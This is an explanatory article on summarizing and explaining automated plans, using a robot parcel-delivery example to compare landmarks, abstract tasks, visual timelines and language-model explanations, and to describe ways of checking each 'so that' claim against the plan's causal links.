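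To rate a feature for the whole plan, the program converts low, medium and high to 0, 0.5 and 1, averages the values across all the feature's occurrences, and converts the average back to a label. Averaging can hide extremes, because a plan with one very safe method and one very dangerous method gets the same rating as a plan whose methods are all moderately risky.

The same features can be used to compare plans. A similar rescue plan includes refuelling but leaves the air defences alone, and relies on a satellite for reconnaissance where the first plan sends a ground team. Myers considers this an important difference, because the two sources provide very different intelligence. The program also calculates an overall distance between plans:

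distance = *w*₁ · (task-feature distance) + *w*₂ · (template-feature distance) + *w*₃ · (role distance)

The task-feature distance is the number of activity types found in only one of the plans, divided by the number found in either. These two plans contain eight types between them and differ in two, which gives 0.25. Their template-feature distance is 0.14 and their role distance is 0.53. The weights add up to 1, so with equal weights the plans are 0.31 apart.

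Myers tested the method on nine rescue plans written by someone outside the summarization research. Plans written as small variants of each other were close together, at 0.15 or less, and the smallest and largest plans were furthest apart, at up to 0.58. These distances match the plan writer's intentions, but the test did not involve readers. The method also takes a lot of preparation, since the expert had to define 25 features and more than 75 roles for the rescue domain. Myers concedes that designing a metatheory remains "a bit of an art".

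A strategic summary of the two-parcel plan might be "One robot delivers both parcels by hand in two trips, using the key from the cabinet." This is useful to someone choosing between a robot and a courier, but it leaves out almost everything about the order of events. The unattended office would appear in it only if the expert had thought of a suitable feature. Even then, Myers's features belong to single tasks and methods, while the danger here comes from combining steps that are harmless on their own.

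Timing might help identify which details a summary should keep. In *Temporal Summarization of Plans*, Myers (2007) looks for regular or exceptional patterns in when things happen. For example, a summary would naturally include an unusually long interval between unlocking a door and locking it.

### Moving up to abstract tasks

If the plan has a hierarchy, a program can replace groups of steps with the abstract tasks they came from, as ROBERT does for its progress bar. The two-parcel plan might become "Fetch the key and deliver the parcels to the locked office." The program can still explain that the robot fetches the key to make the delivery.

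If the delivery task covers everything from unlocking the door to locking it again, a description of the task's preconditions and effects won't show that the door was ever unlocked, because it is locked both before and after the task. The description would be the same even if the robot spent an hour in the lobby before locking the door.

For this reason, some planning researchers give abstract tasks "summary information" about their conditions and effects, derived from the more concrete steps below them. Clement (2006) notes that a program can use this information to identify all potential conflicts between abstract plans. De Silva, Sardina and Padgham (2017), in *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans*, extend the derivation to more conventional kinds of hierarchy. These methods are meant for planning and acting, but a plan summary could use the same information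 to warn readers that the delivery leaves the door unlocked for part of the time.

A simpler remedy is to end the abstract task earlier. If locking the door is a separate task, a causal link connects the delivery to the locking through the fact *door unlocked*. The summary becomes "Fetch the key, deliver the parcels, then lock the door", which at least suggests that the door stays unlocked until the end.

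### Listing the milestones that every plan must reach

Landmarks offer a way to summarize plans that have no hierarchy. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a planner that estimates its distance from the goal by counting the landmarks it still has to reach. In the paper's example about transporting a box, the box must be in a plane at some point in every plan. The planner also works out an order for the landmarks and whether it must achieve any of them more than once. A summary needs this information too, as the goal *door locked* in the parcel problem shows.

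*Explainable Composition of Aggregated Assistants* (2020) summarizes what a software assistant has done using landmarks, the facts that any solution would have had to establish. This leaves out irrelevant steps that the assistant may have taken because it plans while it works. The program puts the landmarks in a suitable order and turns them into text with templates. The user can then ask "how?" to see more detail. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reports that Sreedharan and colleagues similarly summarize a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state, as a partly ordered set of landmarks.

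How much a list of landmarks shortens a plan depends on how many other solutions there are. The original parcel problem has essentially one solution, so each of the nine steps makes a landmark true and the full list is no shorter than the plan. If the office had a second entrance and there were keys in several places, fewer facts would be common to all solutions. The list would be shorter, but it would omit every choice the planner made, such as which key to take and which door to use.

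Landmarks belong to the problem, not to any particular plan. The 15-step plan and the safer 17-step plan therefore have the same landmarks, as does a plan in which the robot returns to the lobby for no reason. If someone deleted "take key" from the plan by mistake, a program that computed landmarks from the problem would still report that the robot gets the key. A list of landmarks is therefore more useful for checking a plan than for summarizing it.

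### Letting a language model propose the abstraction

Someone normally has to write the abstract tasks by hand, and a hierarchy that suits one reader may not suit another. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, had the language model GPT-4o write the abstraction instead. They gave it a planning domain, a problem and a sentence about what the abstraction should hide, and asked for a simpler domain and problem in the same formal language. Two programs checked the output for errors, and human experts then graded it.

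The researchers ran each example five times. The last column of the table gives the average score for making the required changes, calculated from the published results. The brackets show the lowest and highest scores for a single example.

| What the model had to hide | Illustration | Examples | Required changes made correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| a detail | omit the view from a hotel room | 10 | 99.7% (97% to 100%) |
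| a choice between actions | "book hotel" and "book Airbnb" become "book accommodation" | 8 | 97% (87% to 100%) |
| a sequence of actions | entering a user name and a password becomes "log in" | 11 | 80% (48% to 100%) |
| a choice between sequences | preparing and giving a workshop, on campus or online, becomes one action | 6 | 61% (44% to 70%) |

Shortening a plan mostly means merging sequences, so the score of 80% is the most relevant one. The model usually merged the actions correctly, and a planner could usually find the right abstract plan. Most of the model's difficulties were with the facts, such as creating one fact to stand for several. Many of these errors would not affect a bare list of abstract steps, but they might make an answer to "why?" wrong, because causal links depend on the facts.

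GPT-4o also sometimes merged too many steps. For example, it could combine collecting a meal from a restaurant and taking it to a customer into one action, where the researchers wanted two. A more specific instruction corrected this. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones would probably score higher.

Better scores would not solve the unlocked-door problem. Banihashemi and colleagues call an abstraction sound, roughly, if every abstract plan that works can be carried out in detail with the same results. They did not formally verify that the model's abstractions meet this standard. Even if the abstractions do meet it, the guarantee applies to the situation after each abstract action, and by then the robot has locked the door.

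### Following the links on a screen

On a screen, a program can shorten a plan without discarding anything, because the user can still call up the details. When the symbols of neighbouring steps would overlap, the timeline by Dias Cantareira and colleagues merges them into a larger symbol that shows how many steps it contains. Zooming in separates them again.

The display highlights the causal links of whichever step the user points at, so the user can trace a chain through the plan one link at a time. Pointing at a merged symbol shows only the links between the group and steps outside it, so links within the group are hidden, as they are with abstract tasks. For example, the link between unlocking the door and locking it is hidden if both steps are in the group, but visible if locking is outside it.

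The display can also show a pattern that no single chain contains. In one example, four planetary rovers collect data and transmit it through a single lander. Highlighting every step that involves the lander shows that it is almost always busy after the first ten seconds, while some rovers are idle. With a second lander, the plan would take 93 seconds instead of 137. In the two-parcel plan, highlighting the steps that involve the door would show a gap between the robot's two visits, with the door being unlocked before the gap and locked only at the end.

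In a pilot study, all nine participants correctly answered a question about which object a robot picked up first, which was meant to test whether they could interpret causal links. Merged symbols were harder to read, and only five of the nine could say how often a certain action occurred in a plan with merged steps.

The 39 people in the later comparison with bar charts also read a written plan and chose the picture that matched it. The wrong pictures showed, for example, goals completed in a different order or steps done by a different robot. In the two rounds of this task, 69% and 77% chose correctly, well above chance, but a sizeable minority chose wrongly or weren't sure.

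The study provides little evidence about long plans, since those in the main comparison had only 16 to 20 steps. Participants also saw static pictures, so they could not zoom in or point at a step to see its links. It is still unknown whether people can use this tool to follow a causal chain through a plan of several hundred steps.

### Testing a summary

People's preferences are a poor guide to whether a summary is faithful. In *PLANTS*, Pallagani, Srivastava and Gupta (2024) had ten people compare three kinds of summary, each condensing several plans for the same goal. For plans from automated planners, they preferred GPT-4o's summaries in 76% of cases. Those summaries had a median length of about 177 tokens (words or parts of words), against 53 for summaries from the researchers' own simple program. The researchers point out that someone still has to check whether such summaries preserve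 what matters for carrying out the plan.

The evidence that people like explanations based on landmarks has the same limitation. In *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), 37 of 39 people preferred a concise explanation based on a landmark to a list of failed plans. But the explanations addressed why a suggested plan could not work, and the study measured which explanation people chose, not how well they understood it.

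A better test is whether readers can reconstruct what the summary leaves out. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes work that shows users partial plans and relies on them to work out the rest. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) tested this ability by showing people examples of an agent's behaviour and asking them to predict what it would do in situations they had not seen. The researchers chose the examples to suit two kinds of reader, one who imitates the actions shown and one who infers the agent's aims. In the parcel plan, a reader who inferred the robot's aims could predict that it would lock the door, but might also expect it to do so between trips.

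Recognizing the right plan is easier than reconstructing it. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants received a summary and had to pick the video of the agent it described. One agent pursued its goal, one was short-sighted and one acted at random. Participants could pass this test with a summary too vague to distinguish two sensible plans that differ only in when the robot locks the door.

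Researchers can also ask readers questions about the plan. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested 20 people on two summaries of how a team of agents cooperates. One summary made the cooperation explicit, while the other showed the team's three most frequent plans and left readers to compare them. Readers answered 4.25 of six questions correctly with the first and 3.1 with the second, in about the same time. For a causal explanation, the questions should include "why?", as they did in the PlanVerb survey.

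Here is how summaries of the two-parcel plan would probably fare. They are illustrations written by hand, and no one has tested them on readers.

| Summary | Can the reader rebuild the steps? | Can the reader spot the unattended office? | Can the reader say why the robot fetches the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By inference: "Take a parcel, get the key, put both parcels in the office and lock up." | mostly | no, unless the program foresees the misunderstanding | yes, from general knowledge |
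| By strategy: "One robot delivers both parcels by hand in two trips, using the key from the cabinet." | only roughly | only if a feature covers it | partly |
| By abstract tasks: "Fetch the key and deliver the parcels to the locked office." | only with the methods at hand | no | yes |
| By landmarks: "The robot has the key, the door is unlocked, both parcels are in the office, the door is locked." | no, because many plans fit | no | partly, from the order |

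Researchers could test whether readers can spot a fault by planting one in the plan, summarizing the plan as usual and seeing who notices. A program can do part of this test without readers. It can change the plan in a way that matters, for example by having the robot lock the door between trips, and summarize both versions. If the summaries are identical, no reader could use them to tell the plans apart, so the program should add a sentence about the door.

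## Can a language model put plan explanations into words reliably?

A program that fills in templates can mention only the causal links it finds in the plan. Its text is tiring to read, but every reason in it is true of the plan. A language model writes more fluently and can adapt its answer to the question and the reader. It can also drop a reason, reverse it or add one that merely sounds plausible. The risk depends on how much of the work the language model does:

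| What the language model does | Who makes the plan | Who finds the reasons | What remains certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords an explanation | planner | explanation program | The plan works, and the reasons are correct until the language model rewords them. |
| Finds the reasons itself | planner | language model | The plan works. |
| Explains its own plan | language model | language model | Nothing, until a program checks the plan. |

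As before, "works" and "correct" mean according to the planning model, which may itself be wrong about the world.

### Rewording reasons that a program has computed

In the system by Fouilhé and colleagues, a planning program works out which of the user's goals conflict. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translates the user's question into a formal query and turns the formal answer into English.

The researchers tested the system on 131 people who had to plan a family's afternoon. Each of the 19 possible goals was worth a set number of points, and not all of them could fit. One group chose questions from a fixed list and got template answers. The other group typed questions freely or picked from the system's suggestions, and the language model wrote the answers.

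| | Templates (65 people) | Language model (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached the top score | 9 | 10 |
| Average number of questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not significant, but the group with the language model rated its interface as significantly more helpful for improving the plan and making the task easier. Asking half as many questions is a smaller saving than it seems, because a single question about whether any other goal would fit could trigger many queries. The group's 11.4 questions amounted to about 42 queries on average.

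It is also unclear how much the wording of the answers contributed to the better ratings, because 62% of the questions the group asked were suggested ones, and the template interface offered no suggestions. The explanations were about conflicting goals, so the study is evidence about this kind of interface, not about causal chains.

The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the language model had translated 91 correctly. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) reports similar figures for a related task, in which six language models translated informal goals written by video game testers into a formal planning language. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%.

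A mistranslated question is hard to notice, because the user gets a correct answer to a different question. The system by Fouilhé and colleagues therefore first shows the user its interpretation of the question. Someone who asks why the robot with the parcel "goes back to the door" could then check whether the system interpreted this as leaving the office or walking over from the cabinet.

In some of the nine errors, the system mistook a new question for a follow-up and passed it straight to the language model that writes the answers, without computing anything. The language model then had to find the answer itself, so the conversation moved from the first row of the table above to the second, and the system didn't tell the user.

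Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the final texts were correct. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure correctness in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*. They had a small open model, gpt-oss:20b, reword 153 computed comparisons between pairs of robot plans, each at three levels of detail. At the most detailed level, the rewording cut the average length from 1,789 words to 132.

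To test whether the meaning had survived, the researchers compared how often each word occurred before and after, ignoring common words such as "and". Average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this measure ignores word order. "Taking the key enables unlocking the door" and "Unlocking the door enables taking the key" would score a perfect 1, although one of them has the reason backwards. The short texts therefore used much the same vocabulary, but they may not have given the same reasons.

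### Letting the language model find the reasons

Giving a language model the plan and letting it answer whatever the user asks takes less preparation. *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (Argenziano, Umili and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot that harvests grapes. GPT-4o received the user's question, the formal description of the robot's actions and the planner's output. The researchers asked it 90 questions, at random points during simulated harvests, about what the robot was doing, had done and would do next.

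A second copy of GPT-4o converted each answer into a list of formal facts, which a program compared with the facts that were true in the plan:

- soundness = correct facts in the answer ÷ all facts in the answer
- completeness = correct facts in the answer ÷ all facts true at that point in the plan

| Question about | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| the present | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| the past | 0.96 | 0.80 |
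| the future | 0.88 | 0.58 |

The program scored each answer about the future by comparing it with every state still to come and taking the average. "I will be at the cabinet" would therefore count as correct for the moment when the robot is there and wrong for all later states, so the lower score for the future doesn't mean that 12% of the predictions were false.

High soundness is reassuring if the user wants to know where the robot is, but it is much less informative about why the robot acts, because the program compared facts and not the connections between them. Suppose the robot explained that it had taken the parcel so that it could unlock the door. It has taken the parcel and will unlock the door, so a comparison of facts would find nothing wrong. The extractor could also have the same weaknesses as the model it was checking, since both were GPT-4o.

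Tests that score the reasons themselves are rarer. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) compared computed reasons with those given by language models. A behaviour tree is a set of nested rules that a robot runs through repeatedly to decide what to do. The researchers knew the true cause because they changed one fact about the situation and waited for the robot to behave differently before asking why it had.

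Their program included the true cause in its answer in all 883 cases where behaviour changed, but it could list as many as 37 explanations for one change and only had to include the right one to be counted correct. Someone still has to choose among the explanations, as with a program that finds thousands of causal chains. The language models often gave causally incorrect reasons, and the smaller of them almost always gave at least one.

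Love and colleagues also cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of behaviour trees less understandable and less trustworthy than template-based ones. People had the opposite preference in the study of the family's afternoon, perhaps because a program computed the reasons in that study, whereas the language model had to find them in the tree in the behaviour tree study.

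How reliably a language model explains behaviour depends heavily on the information it is given. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models explaining an agent's behaviour invented far fewer facts when they were given the decision path, the series of conditions that led to the agent's choice. They sometimes invented more facts with a description based only on states than with no description, apparently because they were more cautious without one. The study also found no significant correlation between how often a language model invented facts and how well it predicted the agent's actions. A language model that can continue the parcel plan correctly may therefore still give the wrong reason for a step.

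If the actions have formal preconditions and effects, making a language model infer the causal links adds little, because a program can find them all in one backward pass and include them in the prompt. The language model is more useful for supplying reasons that the planning model lacks, such as the danger behind ROBERT's rule about the saw battery. The explanation should make clear that these reasons come from general knowledge and not from the plan.

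Researchers could measure how well language models infer causal links, because a program can compute the correct answers. ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 planning questions described in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), already has 130 questions on justifying actions and 130 on landmarks. Questions about claims of the form "A so that B" would be a natural addition.

### Explaining a plan of its own

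If the language model also made the plan, it may explain steps that nobody can carry out. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) told nine language models to give a reason for every step and confirm that the step was correct. Even for the most reliable model, OpenAI's o1, only 73.4% of the planned steps could be executed. They did not score the reasons, but the models' confirmations clearly could not replace checking the steps.

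Those models are now outdated, and language models have become much better planners. Fouilhé and colleagues themselves cite a November 2025 paper by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Results still depend heavily on the model and the setting. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) described tasks to four language models in ordinary English and checked every action against a formal model that the language models were not given. The four included older, cheaper models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the figures don't show what the best current models can do.

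The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it could write out the whole plan in advance. When the language models acted one step at a time and an impossible action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%. They could check the current state before each action, but mostly didn't. Adding a critic to review the agent's actions didn't improve the results.

The most important result for explanation is that the language models recognised the unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. If the cabinet in the parcel problem were empty and there were no other key, such a model might still produce a plan in which the robot unlocks the door, and it could give a plausible reason for every step. A language model can also be wrong about what has already happened. *From Language to Action* (2026) reports that a model's belief that its robot had finished a task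 could differ from the simulator's record.

The remedy is to check the plan before explaining it. A program that has the formal action descriptions can run through the steps and test each precondition, whoever wrote the plan. If the plan passes, the program can recover its causal links in the usual way, and the language model only has to reword them. This is the case in the first row of the table.

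But the links still wouldn't reveal why the language model chose this plan over another. The model's own explanation may not match the process that produced the choice, and a plan validator can't check whether it does. The explanation can still be useful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a slightly different one. People predicted more accurately after reading the model's explanation. The study used general-knowledge questions and old language models. In a comparable test for the parcel plan, people would predict what the language model would have the robot do if the key were somewhere else. If the explanation improved their predictions, that would show it is informative about the model's behaviour, but some of its stated reasons could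 still be false of the plan.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested whether explanations help people spot bad plans. They asked 30 people to accept or reject plans by GPT-4o, half of which were wrong. On average, participants judged 1.52 of two plans correctly without explanations and 1.76 with them, while their trust in the planner did not change significantly. But the researchers had written the explanations by hand, and each one began by saying whether the plan was correct. Participants read this before deciding, whereas those judging without explanations learned the answer only afterwards, so the improvement may come from being told the answer rather than from the reasons given.

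### Checking a paragraph against the plan

A program can test a fluent text by breaking it into claims of the form "A so that B" and looking for each one among the causal links. The following paragraph about the parcel plan is an illustration written by hand, with the kinds of mistakes a language model might make:

> The robot takes the parcel so that it can put it in the office. It goes to the cabinet to get the key, which it needs to unlock the door. It unlocks the door so that it can get the parcel inside. It puts the parcel down so that it can leave the office, and finally it locks the door to keep the parcel safe.

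| Claim | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the parcel so that it can put it down in the office | Step 1 provides *robot has parcel* for step 7 | supported |
| Goes to the cabinet so that it can take the key | Step 2 provides *robot at cabinet* for step 3 | supported |
| Takes the key so that it can unlock the door | Step 3 provides *robot has key* for step 5 | supported |
| Unlocks the door so that it can put the parcel inside | Step 5 provides *door unlocked* for step 6, which provides *robot in office* for step 7 | supported by a chain |
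| Puts the parcel down so that it can leave | No chain leads from step 7 to step 8 | wrong |
| Locks the door so that the parcel is safe | Step 9 achieves the goal *door locked*, but the model has no fact about safety | not in the model |

The wrong claim is easy to miss because it gets the order of the steps right. The robot does put the parcel down before it leaves, but the order only prevents interference. A language model that sees only the sequence can easily conclude that the earlier step makes the later one possible.

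The claim about safety, by contrast, may well be why the owner wants the door locked, so deleting it could make the explanation worse. But the program can't confirm the claim, so it should either mark it as an assumption or ask someone who knows.

By the measures that Argenziano and colleagues use, but counting reasons instead of facts, the paragraph has a soundness of four out of six. Its completeness is five out of 15, because the supported claims cover five of the plan's 15 links from a step to a later step or a goal. Most of the missing links would only bore the reader, but one omission could mislead them. The paragraph mentions the key only for unlocking, so a reader might conclude that the robot could leave the key in the office. A program should therefore also have a list of links that the text must include, such as every use of an object that the robot has to keep.

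After finding a causal chain, the program still has to reject shortcuts such as "unlocks the door to have it locked" and test for redundant steps such as taking the spare key. A language model can also make a claim stronger by rewording it. Changing "takes the key to unlock the door" to "must take this key" keeps the same causal link but requires stronger evidence.

### Rebuilding the explanation from the text

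Splitting the paragraph into claims is itself a language task. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) automates it by translating in both directions. One neural network turns a formal record into English. A second network produces a record from the English alone, and an ordinary program compares it with the original. If the text contains an invented fact, that fact should appear in the second record, where the comparison can detect it.

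The records in their experiment were certificates rather than plans. A certificate proves that a system has or lacks some property. The researchers tried 16 combinations of frontier language models for the two translations, and the best produced sound explanations for 76.1% of 420 certificates. A tiny network trained for the task reached 61.7% with its best single setting, and 90.0% when it switched between several ways of generating the text and the comparison program helped choose among the results. This suggests that for plan explanations, it is worth generating several versions of a paragraph and keeping one that passes the comparison.

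The check also rejected some good texts, because the second network failed to recognise 3.6% of faithful explanations. More worryingly, two networks trained together could come to use an odd phrase with a meaning that a person would not give it. The second network would then rebuild the record perfectly from a text that misleads the reader.

For the parcel plan, the second translator should receive the names of the steps and facts but not the plan. Otherwise it could use the plan to repair a bad sentence without anyone noticing. It should translate "puts the parcel down so that it can leave" into a link from step 7 to step 8, which the comparison would then reject.

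### Tying each sentence to its source

A program can avoid much of this reconstruction by having the language model record the source of each statement. *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for reports on why software agents failed. The reports refer to individual runs by identifier, and a program appends the matching records so that readers can look up the evidence. Experts rated these reports more highly than those of a general coding assistant, but the study does not give an error rate for individual statements.

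*Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that shortens an agent's history by working out which earlier results later steps still need. It stores links from the step that produces a result to the steps that use it. These links closely resemble causal links, and the program keeps them separate from the order of events. Each extracted item retains a reference to the event it came from. If the program can't establish a connection, it marks the connection as uncertain and keeps the affected items in full. The shortened history is meant for the agent, but keeping uncertain items in full would also suit a summary for people.

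Each "so that" in a plan explanation should cite a causal link, with its producer, fact and consumer. For the claim about the key, this would be ⟨take key, robot has key, unlock⟩. Citing only steps is not enough, because the false claim about leaving the office could cite steps 7 and 8, which both exist and come in the stated order. The language model would have no causal link to cite for that claim, and a program could detect an invented one by checking the table.

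A sentence can misstate a link even when the link is genuine, so the program still has to compare the two. This is easier than interpreting a whole paragraph, because there is only one claim to check and the link specifies what it should be. If the sentence fails the check, the program can request a new version or print the template sentence instead.
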